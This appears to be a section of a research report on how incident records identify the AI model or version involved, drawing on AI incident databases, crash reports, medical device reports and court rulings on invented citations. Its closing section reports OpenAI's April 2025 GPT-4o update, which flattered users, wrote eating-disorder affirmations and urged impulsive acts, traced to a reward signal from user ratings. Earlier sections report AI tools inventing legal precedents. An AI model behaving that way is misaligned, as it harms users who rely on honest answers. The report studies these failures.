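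Better software could clean up the spelling but could not recover the model behind Ask Penny, because the customer never knew it. With the controlled list, an analyst would count two reports for the March release, one for the model family and two with an unknown model. The unknown cases would at least be visible. An authority could later ask the hardware chain's supplier which model it had used that month and apply the answer to every Ask Penny report from the same period.

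Whoever maintains such a list has to add each model release, often within days, and decide what to do about fine-tuned copies that only one company uses. The list also needs an "unknown" option to discourage guessing.

Perset and colleagues note that lists of predefined answers make reports more consistent and easier to compare. They use such lists for country, harm type and business function, and they borrow an existing international classification for industry, but they name no equivalent list for AI models.

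### What other forms add

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose 30 fields for AI incidents in telecommunications, energy and similar networks, including one for the version. They compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository, a collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, to find gaps. Neither had a version field, so they added "Application version", defined as the specific version of the AI application in use.

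When a network operator installs AI as part of a software release, this number may also determine which model is in use. It may not do so for a chatbot that calls a rented model over the internet, and the schema has no separate field for that model. The closest field is "Application technology", where someone could write "Larch 4 Small" or just "language model".

In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) also examined whether analysts could combine AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They submitted an incident to each and compared the published fields. Only six matched: the incident's number, title, description and date, the developer, and the deployer. In their comparison, AIAAIC had a field for the system's name and the AI Incident Database did not, though it now tags implicated systems. Anyone who merged the two could therefore count incidents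 by company but not by product. A version field in one database would have had the same problem until the other adopted a compatible one.

A sample form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) comes closer to identifying the model, with separate boxes for its name, version and release date. The first two are marked with an asterisk. The reporter fills in these boxes for every system known to have possibly contributed to the incident, so an agent and the model that checked its work could each have a separate entry.

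The most detailed request for technical information comes from Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, a proposal for mandatory reporting that the Georgetown centre CSET published. Because existing databases hold few technical details, Dixon and Frase would make companies attach three documents to a mandatory report:

- a system card, covering the data, models and code that make up the system
- a model card, covering the model's details, intended use, evaluation data and training data
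- a datasheet, covering what the training data contains and how the developer collected it

Dixon and Frase compare these documents to the nutrition labels that US law requires on food. An investigator would learn far more about training from them than from any OECD criterion. Dixon and Frase also divide the work according to who has the knowledge, so members of the public would complete a shorter form about the incident, the system and the circumstances.

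A model card does not necessarily identify the version involved in an incident. A developer may write one card at launch and then update the model several times, so the card would describe the wrong version if the incident followed an update. The company filing the report may also be a deployer without access to the datasheet. Dixon and Frase do not list the version as a separate element, but CSET recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that are not apparent at the time of filing. Such an agency could ask the developer which version was running.

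### The draft international standard

The OECD's 29 criteria are now the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing through their joint committee on AI. The OECD presented its framework to that committee in the spring of 2025 and asked for it to be made into a standard, and work began that July.

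In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris, who edits the standard, describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of 19 October 2027. Garris lists the remaining stages as a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft. The elements fall into five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and "other". The incident category, which describes the harm, is the largest.

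A separate category for the AI system would be a natural place to split the model's name from its version. Garris gives the categories without listing the 36 elements, so it is unclear whether the draft changes criterion 8. The guiding principle is to stay compatible with the OECD framework. That probably rules out dropping the field, and it makes it harder to require a version, since reports that met the OECD's rules without one would become incomplete. An optional field for the model beneath the product would be easier to add.

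Such a field would not oblige anyone to report a version, because the draft lets others decide who must report an incident, when and to whom. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, the British standards body's notice of the original proposal, adds that the framework does not aim to prove that an AI system caused an incident. Proof would require an investigation by an authority, which would first have to identify the system.

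The proposal's case for acting quickly is that countries will find it much harder to align their forms once each has its own. The same applies to the version field. If authorities first collect several years of free text, somebody will later have to match "Ask Penny" and "larch-4-small-latest" to models, and the suppliers may have deleted their logs by then. Garris's list of schemes examined for the standard includes the US and European rules for reporting faulty medical devices, which have had to deal with the same problem.

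## Crash and medical device reports, where identifiers are required

Two US agencies were collecting reports about automated products before ChatGPT existed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports of medical device failures for decades. Both ask for more exact product identification than the OECD does on its form, so an outsider can trace an identifier from an agency's form to its public file and see where it gets lost.

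### Crashes that companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) applies to named carmakers, suppliers and fleet operators, and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, as in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to stay attentive. The agency listed software updates, including over-the-air updates, among the possible sources of danger, so it had a reason to care about versions from the start.

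The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report the crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes where a vehicle needed towing, and companies must report many less serious crashes monthly.

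In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA expected about 110 companies to make 9,574 submissions a year, including 445 updates to earlier reports. That is roughly six times the number of incidents the AI Incident Database had collected in total by spring 2026. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time, including an hour from an engineer and twenty minutes from a lawyer.

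### A compulsory version field

The version field has changed at least twice. Until May 2023, NHTSA asked companies to enter the hardware and software version numbers in use at the time of the crash in a single field. For the next two years, it had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions, according to its data dictionary for that period, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). The split is useful because a car's computer and its software can change independently, and the same software may behave differently on an older computer.

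The 2025 amendment reduced the number of fields on the form, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). The order now mentions only one version field, "Automation Feature Version", and describes the answer as a name, "such as a trade name or other designator". A loose reading would let a company answer with a brand such as Autopilot, which has covered many software releases. The regulator then couldn't tell which release was involved, much like an editor who has only the name ChatGPT.

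Companies cannot skip the field the way they can skip criterion 8 on the OECD's form. NHTSA requires them to answer every question or explain why they can't, and the penalty for failing to respond fully can reach $27,874 per violation per day. On the form used until 2025, each version field had two companion fields, one to mark the version as unknown and one to mark it as confidential. Readers of the public file could therefore tell whether a company didn't know the version or knew it and wanted it kept private. They can't tell this from the tags in the AI Incident Database.

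The answer was free text of up to 512 characters, which makes inconsistent spellings likely, as with the invented Larch 4. This is less of a problem here because the company that built the system often fills in the form, and it knows its own release names. An analyst would mostly compare versions from the same company, so it would not matter if two companies numbered theirs differently.

A weakness of the 2025 order is that the version is not on its list of items that companies must update after a five-day report. A company must file an update when it learns something materially new about a listed item, such as the vehicle's identification number, the severity of the injuries or the damage. If it enters "unknown" for the version in the first week and finds the version in the car's logs a month later, it has no duty under that list to correct the entry. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash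 Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, adds that companies need not look for further details after the first report.

Manufacturers don't report some crashes on the form because they never hear of them. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports' response to NHTSA's plan to extend the order, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the second, in Philadelphia, a month after it happened, when federal crash investigators got in touch. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make companies look for crashes whenever they have the technical means.

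Uneven detection can also distort comparisons between versions. If a new release made cars transmit more data, the manufacturer would hear about more crashes on that release, even if the number of crashes per mile stayed the same.

### Counting usable versions

The layout of the 2023 to 2025 files lets anyone measure how often each company disclosed a version. An analyst would first keep only the latest edition of each report, since an updated report appears as a new row. They would then group the rows by company, set aside those marked unknown or confidential, and read the remaining entries, because a brand name or a stray comment is no more usable than a blank.

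Electrek, a news site about electric cars, pointed out that Tesla's entries in the driver assistance file were redacted where other carmakers' were not. An analyst who dropped the redacted rows would be studying only the companies that were willing to publish, and could not draw any conclusions about Tesla's releases.

Changes in the reporting rules also make crash counts harder to compare over time. Before June 2025, several companies often had to report the same crash, and every crash of a car with an automated driving system had to be reported, however slight. The amended order removed most duplicates and some minor crashes. A release from the summer of 2025 could therefore appear safer than the one before it merely because NHTSA no longer required some reports. A careful comparison would use only the types of crash that companies had to report under both sets of rules.

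### Vehicle identifiers and mileage

Companies also report the full vehicle identification number, a 17-character code unique to each vehicle. NHTSA publishes only the first 11 characters, which indicate details such as the manufacturer, model year and factory, because the last six could be used to identify the people in the crash. The agency publishes its own code in their place, the Same Vehicle ID, which shows whether the same car appears in more than one incident. A second code, the Same Incident ID, links reports about the same crash.

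With the full vehicle identification number, NHTSA can ask a manufacturer which software a car had on the day of a crash, even if the original report left the version out. The public code is less informative, but analysts can use it to tell whether two crashes involved the same car and, if the company disclosed the versions, whether the software had changed between them. NHTSA warns that the code may be missing or wrong if the identification number is missing or wrong.

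The older form also recorded the car's odometer reading at the time of the crash. A car might have driven 40,000 miles in total, 5,000 of them with driver assistance on and 300 on the latest release, but the odometer reading would give only the total. These readings also came only from cars that crashed, whereas calculating a release's crash rate requires the distance driven on it by all cars, including those that didn't crash.

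As with chatbot failures, more reports don't necessarily mean more harm per use. Suppose 30 crash reports list release 12 of a driving system and 60 list release 13. If drivers covered three times as many miles on release 13, reported crashes per mile fell by a third.

NHTSA does not require companies to report the size of their fleets or how far their vehicles drive. When it asked for comments in 2026, some commenters suggested adding total mileage. NHTSA declined because it uses the order to get early warning of possible defects and did not design it for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It can ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation. Anyone comparing crash rates across software versions would therefore have to get each version's mileage from the companies or estimate it.

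Recall records can partly make up for a redacted software version. When a carmaker fixes a safety defect with an over-the-air update, the agency tracks the fix under its recall procedures and publishes the information. An analyst could compare the date of the fix with the date of a crash. But the public crash files give only the month and year, and private owners may install an update some time after its release, so the match would be uncertain for crashes close to the fix.

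### Tesla's case for confidentiality

Under the 2025 order, a company may ask NHTSA to keep three answers confidential: the version, the free-text narrative of the crash, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work). The company has to support its request, but NHTSA withholds the answers from the public while its chief counsel decides, so a redaction may mean only that the company has asked for confidentiality.

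The Washington Post sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get this information for Tesla's cars. In a filing that Electrek quoted, Tesla argued that competitors could use the hardware and software versions to judge how well each version worked and calculate how many crashes it had. Tesla relied on a declaration by Eddie Gates, its director for field reliability engineering. The argument is unusually direct evidence that the field is informative, because safety researchers would want to make the same comparisons between versions.

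According to ArenaEV, the newspaper replied that drivers can already see the version in their own cars. That weakens any claim that the version number itself is a secret, but it only partly answers Tesla, whose objection concerns the connection between versions and crashes. A competitor can buy a Tesla and read the number on the screen, but it still can't find out which releases were running in the cars that crashed.

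In April 2026, a federal judge in Washington largely sided with Tesla. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge found that disclosing the versions and narratives would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown the same for the operational design domain. The ruling also shows that Tesla had given NHTSA version data, so for these crashes the data is missing from the public record because of the decision to withhold it.

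Crash counts by version are easy to misread without mileage, as the companies could point out, but that is a better argument for publishing the mileage too than for withholding both. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but thinks the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

A regulator can use information that it cannot publish. In December 2025, NHTSA requested data from Tesla about 22 reported crashes. Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its answer private in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). NHTSA could combine such answers with versions and mileage to calculate each release's crash rate. Whether it does so depends on its priorities, and outsiders could not check the result. An authority that receives confidential incident reports from AI developers is in the same position.

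NHTSA could also publish software versions in coded form, as it already does with the end of each identification number. "Release 13" might appear in the public file as "T-047", so readers could see that ten crashes involved the same release without learning which one it was. This would do more to protect the release's name than to meet Tesla's objection, because competitors could still count the crashes for each code. They might also identify the release by comparing the first month in which a code appeared with the date of a public update. Publishing the codes a year late would make them less useful to competitors, but also to anyone hoping to spot a dangerous release early.

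### From a medical report to an approval file

The regulator received Tesla's version data, but the public file does not include it. In medical device reports, identifying details are often missing or wrong before the reports become public. The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), from which anyone can download them. Manufacturers must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions, while clinicians and patients may report them voluntarily.

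Several identifiers can connect a report to a product, and they differ in how closely they pin it down.

| Identifier | What it identifies | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Product code | A type of device, from any manufacturer | The manufacturer, the device and its algorithm |
| Clearance or approval number | One application to the FDA | Software changes made afterwards |
| Device identifier | One manufacturer's particular model of device | Smaller software releases |
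| Production identifier | A batch, a serial number or, for downloaded software, the version number | How the manufacturer trained the algorithm |

The device identifier and production identifier together make up the unique device identifier. Manufacturers print it on the label of a physical device. Stand-alone medical software must display it at startup or in a menu, so a hospital employee can copy it into a report. The FDA thus expects users to routinely see the version of downloaded medical software, but a public file may not include the version for every injury.

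Suppose a hospital uses ScanFirst, a hypothetical program that looks for strokes in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. It misses a stroke, and the hospital files a report with the full identifier. An investigator can look up the device identifier in GUDID, a public FDA catalogue that lists the manufacturer, the product code and the number of the FDA application. With that number, the investigator can find the agency's file on ScanFirst, where a summary may describe how the manufacturer tested it. The production identifier gives the version that was running, so the investigator can also search for other reports about the same version.

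If the hospital gives only the product's name, the investigator can probably still find the file but not the version. The manufacturer may have updated ScanFirst several times since the FDA cleared it, and not every change needs a new application. A report with only a product code could refer to any program of the same type, including a competitor's.

AI can also be one small part of a larger device. If the stroke-detection software came built into a scanner, the identifier on the label would be the scanner's. A report about a missed stroke would then look much like a report about a faulty cable, unless the person filing it said that the algorithm had failed. The hospital may not file a report at all if everyone assumes the radiologist overlooked the stroke.

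### Studies of AI devices in MAUDE

Researchers looking for AI in the database have had to rely on the broader identifiers. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, a retrospective analysis of FDA databases, linked GUDID to MAUDE through product codes. These codes can show which types of software appear in injury reports, but they cannot connect an injury to a specific release. The study also cautions that MAUDE cannot show how common a problem is, because many events go unreported and some descriptions are incomplete or inaccurate.

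*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes a different method, in which researchers downloaded all the reports published up to 31 August 2024 and searched them for manufacturer and device names. They sorted the problems into 27 international categories and noted which categories had at least one report for each device. One category, A11, covers software, both conventional programs and AI systems. At that level, an algorithm that misread a scan and a program that crashed on opening would fall into the same category.

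The lack of a label for AI makes searching slow as well as imprecise. For *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, researchers searched several regulators' databases and had to adapt their method to each one. The standard naming systems for medical devices had no codes specific to AI, so the researchers screened reports by hand. They also tried text-analysis software, but it was not accurate enough for such complex material. Reports also varied in detail, even within a country.

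Babic and colleagues (2025) give the most critical assessment, in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They examined reports about AI-based devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 to 2023. Their published data include 823 devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for products substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Much of the information they looked for was missing, and some columns were completely empty. The fields that reporters had filled in were often inaccurate, vague or misleading.

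A version field added to AI incident reports could likewise exist for years without producing usable data. A wrong version, like a guessed developer, may be worse than a blank. Counting completed fields would not reveal wrong entries, so an authority would also need to check a sample against the manufacturers' logs.

Babic and colleagues consider the most serious omission to be information about the data manufacturers used to train and test their algorithms. The reports don't include how much data there was, where it came from or whether it represented the patients on whom hospitals use the device. An algorithm trained mainly on scans from one hospital might do worse at another with different equipment, and readers couldn't learn why from the injury reports.

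A hospital wouldn't have to describe a device's training data if the report had a reliable identifier and the manufacturer described the data once, in a file that anyone could look up. Like a model card, the file would have to be updated when the software changes. The same arrangement could also work for AI models.

Babic and colleagues recommend changes to make MAUDE more relevant to AI devices, but they also propose ways to monitor these devices without relying on reports of individual events. For example, a hospital that regularly compared ScanFirst's results with patients' final diagnoses would know how many scans each version had read and how many strokes it had missed.

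## Invented citations in court filings and the tools nobody names

Carmakers have to tell a regulator which software was running in a crash, but when a chatbot invents a legal precedent, the public record usually starts with a judge's ruling. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected such rulings since April 2025 in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a free online table. It covers court decisions about citations, quotations or arguments that an AI tool made up, or "hallucinated". The table has a column for the AI tool, but most entries don't name one.

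### How a ruling enters the table

Charlotin includes a ruling if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

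The table had 116 cases on 25 May 2025, when Willison wrote about it, 1,455 a year later, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

Each row gives the case, the court, the date of the ruling, the type of party that used AI, the tool, the kind of error, the outcome and any financial penalty. Like the date of a lawsuit, the ruling date can mislead anyone trying to work out which model the party used. In one New York case, a lawyer filed papers with invented authorities on 11 October 2023, and the court ruled on 11 January 2024.

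If nobody has named the tool, Charlotin normally uses one of two labels. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, he told Burton that "Implied" means the court suspects AI but nobody has admitted using it. "Unidentified" means that someone admitted using AI without saying which tool. Some older entries don't fit these definitions. For example, Charlotin labels a Spanish lawyer's case "Unidentified", although the lawyer blamed a database error for nineteen invented Constitutional Court decisions.

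### How many entries name a tool

Three counts cover the US entries. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 cases involving lawyers or paralegals in October 2025. Burton counted 342 cases up to the same month, including those of people who represented themselves. Vaquill, which sells legal data, counted 587 entries involving lawyers in October 2026. The last three rows of the table below give counts for batches of Charlotin's entries from around the world.

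| Entries | Total | Tool named | "Implied" | "Unidentified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lawyers, to October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 114 | 34 | 80 with no tool named | (included at left) |
| All US parties, to October 2025 (Burton) | 342 | about 58 | 195 | 89 |
| US lawyers, to October 2026 (Vaquill) | 587 | 117 | 321 | 145 |
| Worldwide, April 2023 to September 2024 | 48 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Worldwide, 4 to 17 November 2025 | 50 | 4 | 38 | 8 |
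| Worldwide, 13 to 26 January 2026 | 50 | 2 | 42 | 6 |

Entries identify models much less often than tools. Among the 148 rulings in the three worldwide batches, only two entries give more than a product name. One reads "CHATGPT 3" and the other, in Charlotin's January batch, reads "OpenAI ChatGPT-4o". Neither gives a dated version. An unusually specific entry from May 2025 lists Westlaw's AI tools and "GPT4.5 Deep Research (Pro)", which identifies a model and the mode it was running in.

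The share of entries that name a tool also seems to be falling. Among US lawyers it was 30% in Pfefferkorn's count and 20% in Vaquill's a year later. Over that year the number of entries grew about fivefold, while those naming ChatGPT roughly tripled, from 18 to 57. A plot of only the ChatGPT entries would therefore show much slower growth than the full table.

### Why the tool goes unnamed

When a judge finds an invented precedent, whoever signed the filing is responsible for it. In the Spanish case, the court considered the origin of the citations irrelevant because the lawyer had a duty to check them whether they came from AI, a badly kept database or the lawyer's own invention. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw. Vaquill quotes the American appeals court's warning in that case that the risk remains even when the tool comes from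 a trusted provider.

The evidence supports that warning. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested AI products sold to lawyers and found that the errors in Westlaw's included reporting the opposite of what a court had decided in one ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17% to 33% from this research. A judge has little reason to find out which product a lawyer used if every citation needs checking anyway.

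The person who signed a filing may not know which AI tool produced its citations. In a Massachusetts case, junior staff found the citations with an AI system that the ruling does not name, and the supervising lawyer did not know they had used AI. A Missouri man who represented himself had paid an online consultant to write his appeal. In a Brazilian case, the document's pages carried the mark of MobiOffice, an office program, and Charlotin records that the court confirmed the program had a built-in AI writing assistant. The mark identified the product but not the model it used.

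Other filers know which tool they used but don't disclose it. When her opponent accused her of using AI, a Wisconsin woman did not respond to the accusation and cited eight new cases, four of which also appeared to be fictitious. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty had she been more forthcoming. She had named two legal research services among her sources, but the court did not determine which of them produced the errors.

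Rules written in response to these cases focus on checking filings for accuracy. According to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026), the Fifth Circuit had proposed a certificate stating either that the filer had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. Neither option required naming the program, and the court decided not to adopt the certificate. UNC Law Library describes a state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. A federal judge in Georgia ordered one lawyer to attach to every future filing a sworn statement that he had personally checked its citations and quotations.

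In March 2024, a Dutch appeals court gave no weight to ChatGPT's statements about a property valuation, partly because the taxpayer's representative had not disclosed the questions put to it. The court came closer to asking how ChatGPT had produced its answer. The model version would also have mattered, because the answer depends on the version as well as the questions.

Courts that want to identify the model would have to ask for more than the tool's name, since most filers would answer "ChatGPT". They could use a form with fields for the product, the model label shown on the screen and the date of the conversation, and let filers answer "unknown".

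### What the missing names allow

Records that list no tool leave a wide range of possible values for the share of these cases that involved ChatGPT. Suppose a table has *n* records, of which *k* list ChatGPT and *u* list no tool. ChatGPT's share is *k/n* if none of the unknown cases involved it, and (*k* + *u*)/*n* if all of them did. Without further information, the true share could be anywhere between the two.

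In Vaquill's count, *n* is 587, *k* is about 57 and *u* is 470. The 470 includes the 466 entries with one of the two labels and four others that name no tool. The lower limit is 57/587, or 10%, and the upper limit is 527/587, or 90%.

| Count | *n* | *k* | *u* | Lowest share | Highest share | Share among named tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfefferkorn | 114 | 18 | 80 | 16% | 86% | 53% |
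| Burton | 342 | 30 | 284 | 9% | 92% | 52% |
| Vaquill | 587 | 57 | 470 | 10% | 90% | 49% |

The width of the range is *u/n*, the fraction of records that don't name the tool, so collecting more cases does not narrow it. For US lawyers, the range widened from 70 percentage points in 2025 to 80 in 2026, although the table had grown fivefold. Asking lawyers which tool they used would narrow it. By Charlotin's definition, the lawyers in the 145 "Unidentified" cases had already admitted using AI. If judges had got the tool's name from all of them, the range would have shrunk to 55 points.

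These limits are also too wide to rank the products. Vaquill found 14 entries that mention Claude, which puts its share between 2% and 82%, overlapping most of ChatGPT's range. ChatGPT is probably more common, since far more people have used it, but that conclusion relies on outside knowledge. The limits for a single model are almost uninformative. One of the 50 rulings from January 2026 names GPT-4o, and any of the other 49 could have involved it, including the one that names only "ChatGPT", so its share could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

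Some "Implied" cases may not have involved AI. Charlotin keeps that label on an insurance case in Missouri, although the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that the errors came from a human source. Removing such cases would raise the lower limit of the calculated range and reduce the upper one, so the true share would still fall within the original range. An entry may also list one tool when the filer used two, which is a bigger complication.

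People tend to quote the figure in the last column of the table. Pfefferkorn correctly reported that half of the cases that specified a tool involved ChatGPT. Applying that share to all 114 cases means assuming that ChatGPT users were as likely to have their tool named as users of other tools. The three counts agree closely, but they all draw on one table, so any bias in who discloses would affect all three.

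One reason to doubt the assumption is that some people get an AI answer without opening a chatbot. In a British case from 2026, a senior prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian as understanding that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. A former solicitor in another British case denied using AI and said he had relied on Google searches, so Charlotin lists the tool as "Google Search (Allegedly)". People who don't realise they used AI can't name it, which would make search engines look like a rarer source of AI answers than they are. Lawyers may also be quicker to name a professional research product than a free chatbot, because it makes them look more careful.

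Even a moderate difference in how often users' tools are named changes the estimate of ChatGPT's share. Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT and 60 mention only other tools. If ChatGPT users were twice as likely as others to have their tool named, ChatGPT's true share would be about 32%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 66%. The table doesn't show which is closer. The same problem affects Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), which reported that filers with hallucinated material were most often using chatbots. This may well be true, but the tool column can't establish it. Editors of the AI Incident Database avoid this kind of error by refusing to guess a developer from its market share.

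### More cases, then fewer

Vaquill counted 4 entries involving US lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. Charlotin started collecting only in April 2025 and had to search back for earlier rulings, so the increase doesn't by itself show that AI tools were getting worse.

People were also using AI for far more legal work. A study of US filings by people without lawyers estimated that the share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the study for relying on a commercial AI detector whose cited benchmark did not include legal text, so the exact figures are doubtful. Court activity does support an increase. The Decoder reported that by the second quarter of 2025, plaintiffs without lawyers were generating 158% more docket entries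 (items on a court's record of a case) in the first 180 days than before AI, compared with 23% more in lawyers' cases.

Courts and opposing lawyers also have more help spotting invented citations. Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, now flag invented cases that have appeared in rulings. Charlotin built his own citation checker, PelAIkan. In a Kansas case, the court did not establish whether the filing contained hallucinations, but PelAIkan found at least two. Better checkers can therefore raise the count even if the tools lawyers use stay the same.

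Quarterly case counts fell in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, and reports that Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The table grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but then had only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions appear to belong to earlier periods. The recent figures will probably rise.

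An experiment can test Charlotin's explanation more directly because the researchers choose the model. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had been the default in free ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release from 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

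Newer models also cited more cases per document and cited more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The number of citations matters because a single invented case can bring a penalty. If errors occurred independently, a model that invented 1.23% of its citations would have a 12% chance of inventing at least one in a brief with ten citations, and a 22% chance in a brief with twenty. At GPT-5.1's rate, the chance with ten citations would be 49%.

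Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that a model misdescribed, and their newest model predates the 2026 decline, so their results neither confirm nor rule out Charlotin's explanation for it. They show that the rate can rise from one default model to a later one under the same product name. If filers had recorded which model version they used, an analyst could check whether briefs written with GPT-5.1 contained more invented citations than those written with GPT-4o. As it is, both would most likely appear as "Implied" in Charlotin's table.

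## The April 2025 GPT-4o update, a harm traced to one version

Lawyers who file invented citations seldom say which model wrote them. In spring 2025, by contrast, OpenAI publicly linked a change in ChatGPT's behaviour to one version of GPT-4o, then the default model, and gave the dates when that version reached users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should have pushed back.

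### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

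OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, so users had to discover it from the answers. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

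Outsiders could see the behaviour but not its cause. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to a system prompt change that might have been responsible. This was a reasonable guess, but OpenAI's longer account attributed the behaviour to training. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared the longer one to an engineering team's report after an outage.

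### Why OpenAI could not isolate the cause

OpenAI trains each new version of GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. Among other changes, the update was also meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data.

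OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings make up a fifth of the total score, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change has the same effect as giving ratings another fifth, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8. Either change alone would be harmless, so testing them separately would find nothing wrong.

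Three changes can be combined in eight ways, including none and all three. Testing each change alone and then the finished update leaves the three pairs untested, and every further change doubles the number of combinations. OpenAI would also have needed a way to score sycophancy, which its pre-release tests lacked. Its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

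OpenAI's published account firmly establishes which version was sycophantic, but its explanation of the cause is tentative. The company wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Comparing the days before, during and after

The episode was traceable because OpenAI named the model, dated the change, withdrew the version and published an account of how it had trained it. With the model's name and the date of the change, an analyst can sort conversations into those before and after the update. The rollback adds a third period, when the old version was running again.

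The third period, after the rollback, makes the comparison much stronger. Suppose reviewers graded 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from each period and found excessive agreement in 50 before the update, 150 during it and 50 after the rollback. Growth in ChatGPT's use would not explain this pattern, because each sample is the same size and use did not fall back to its earlier level on the Monday of the rollback. A general drift in what people ask about would also be unlikely to reverse that same day.

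Public complaints are a worse measure of flattery than sampled conversations. Once examples spread online, more people would look for flattery and post their own examples, so complaints could rise and fall with the update more than the flattery itself did.

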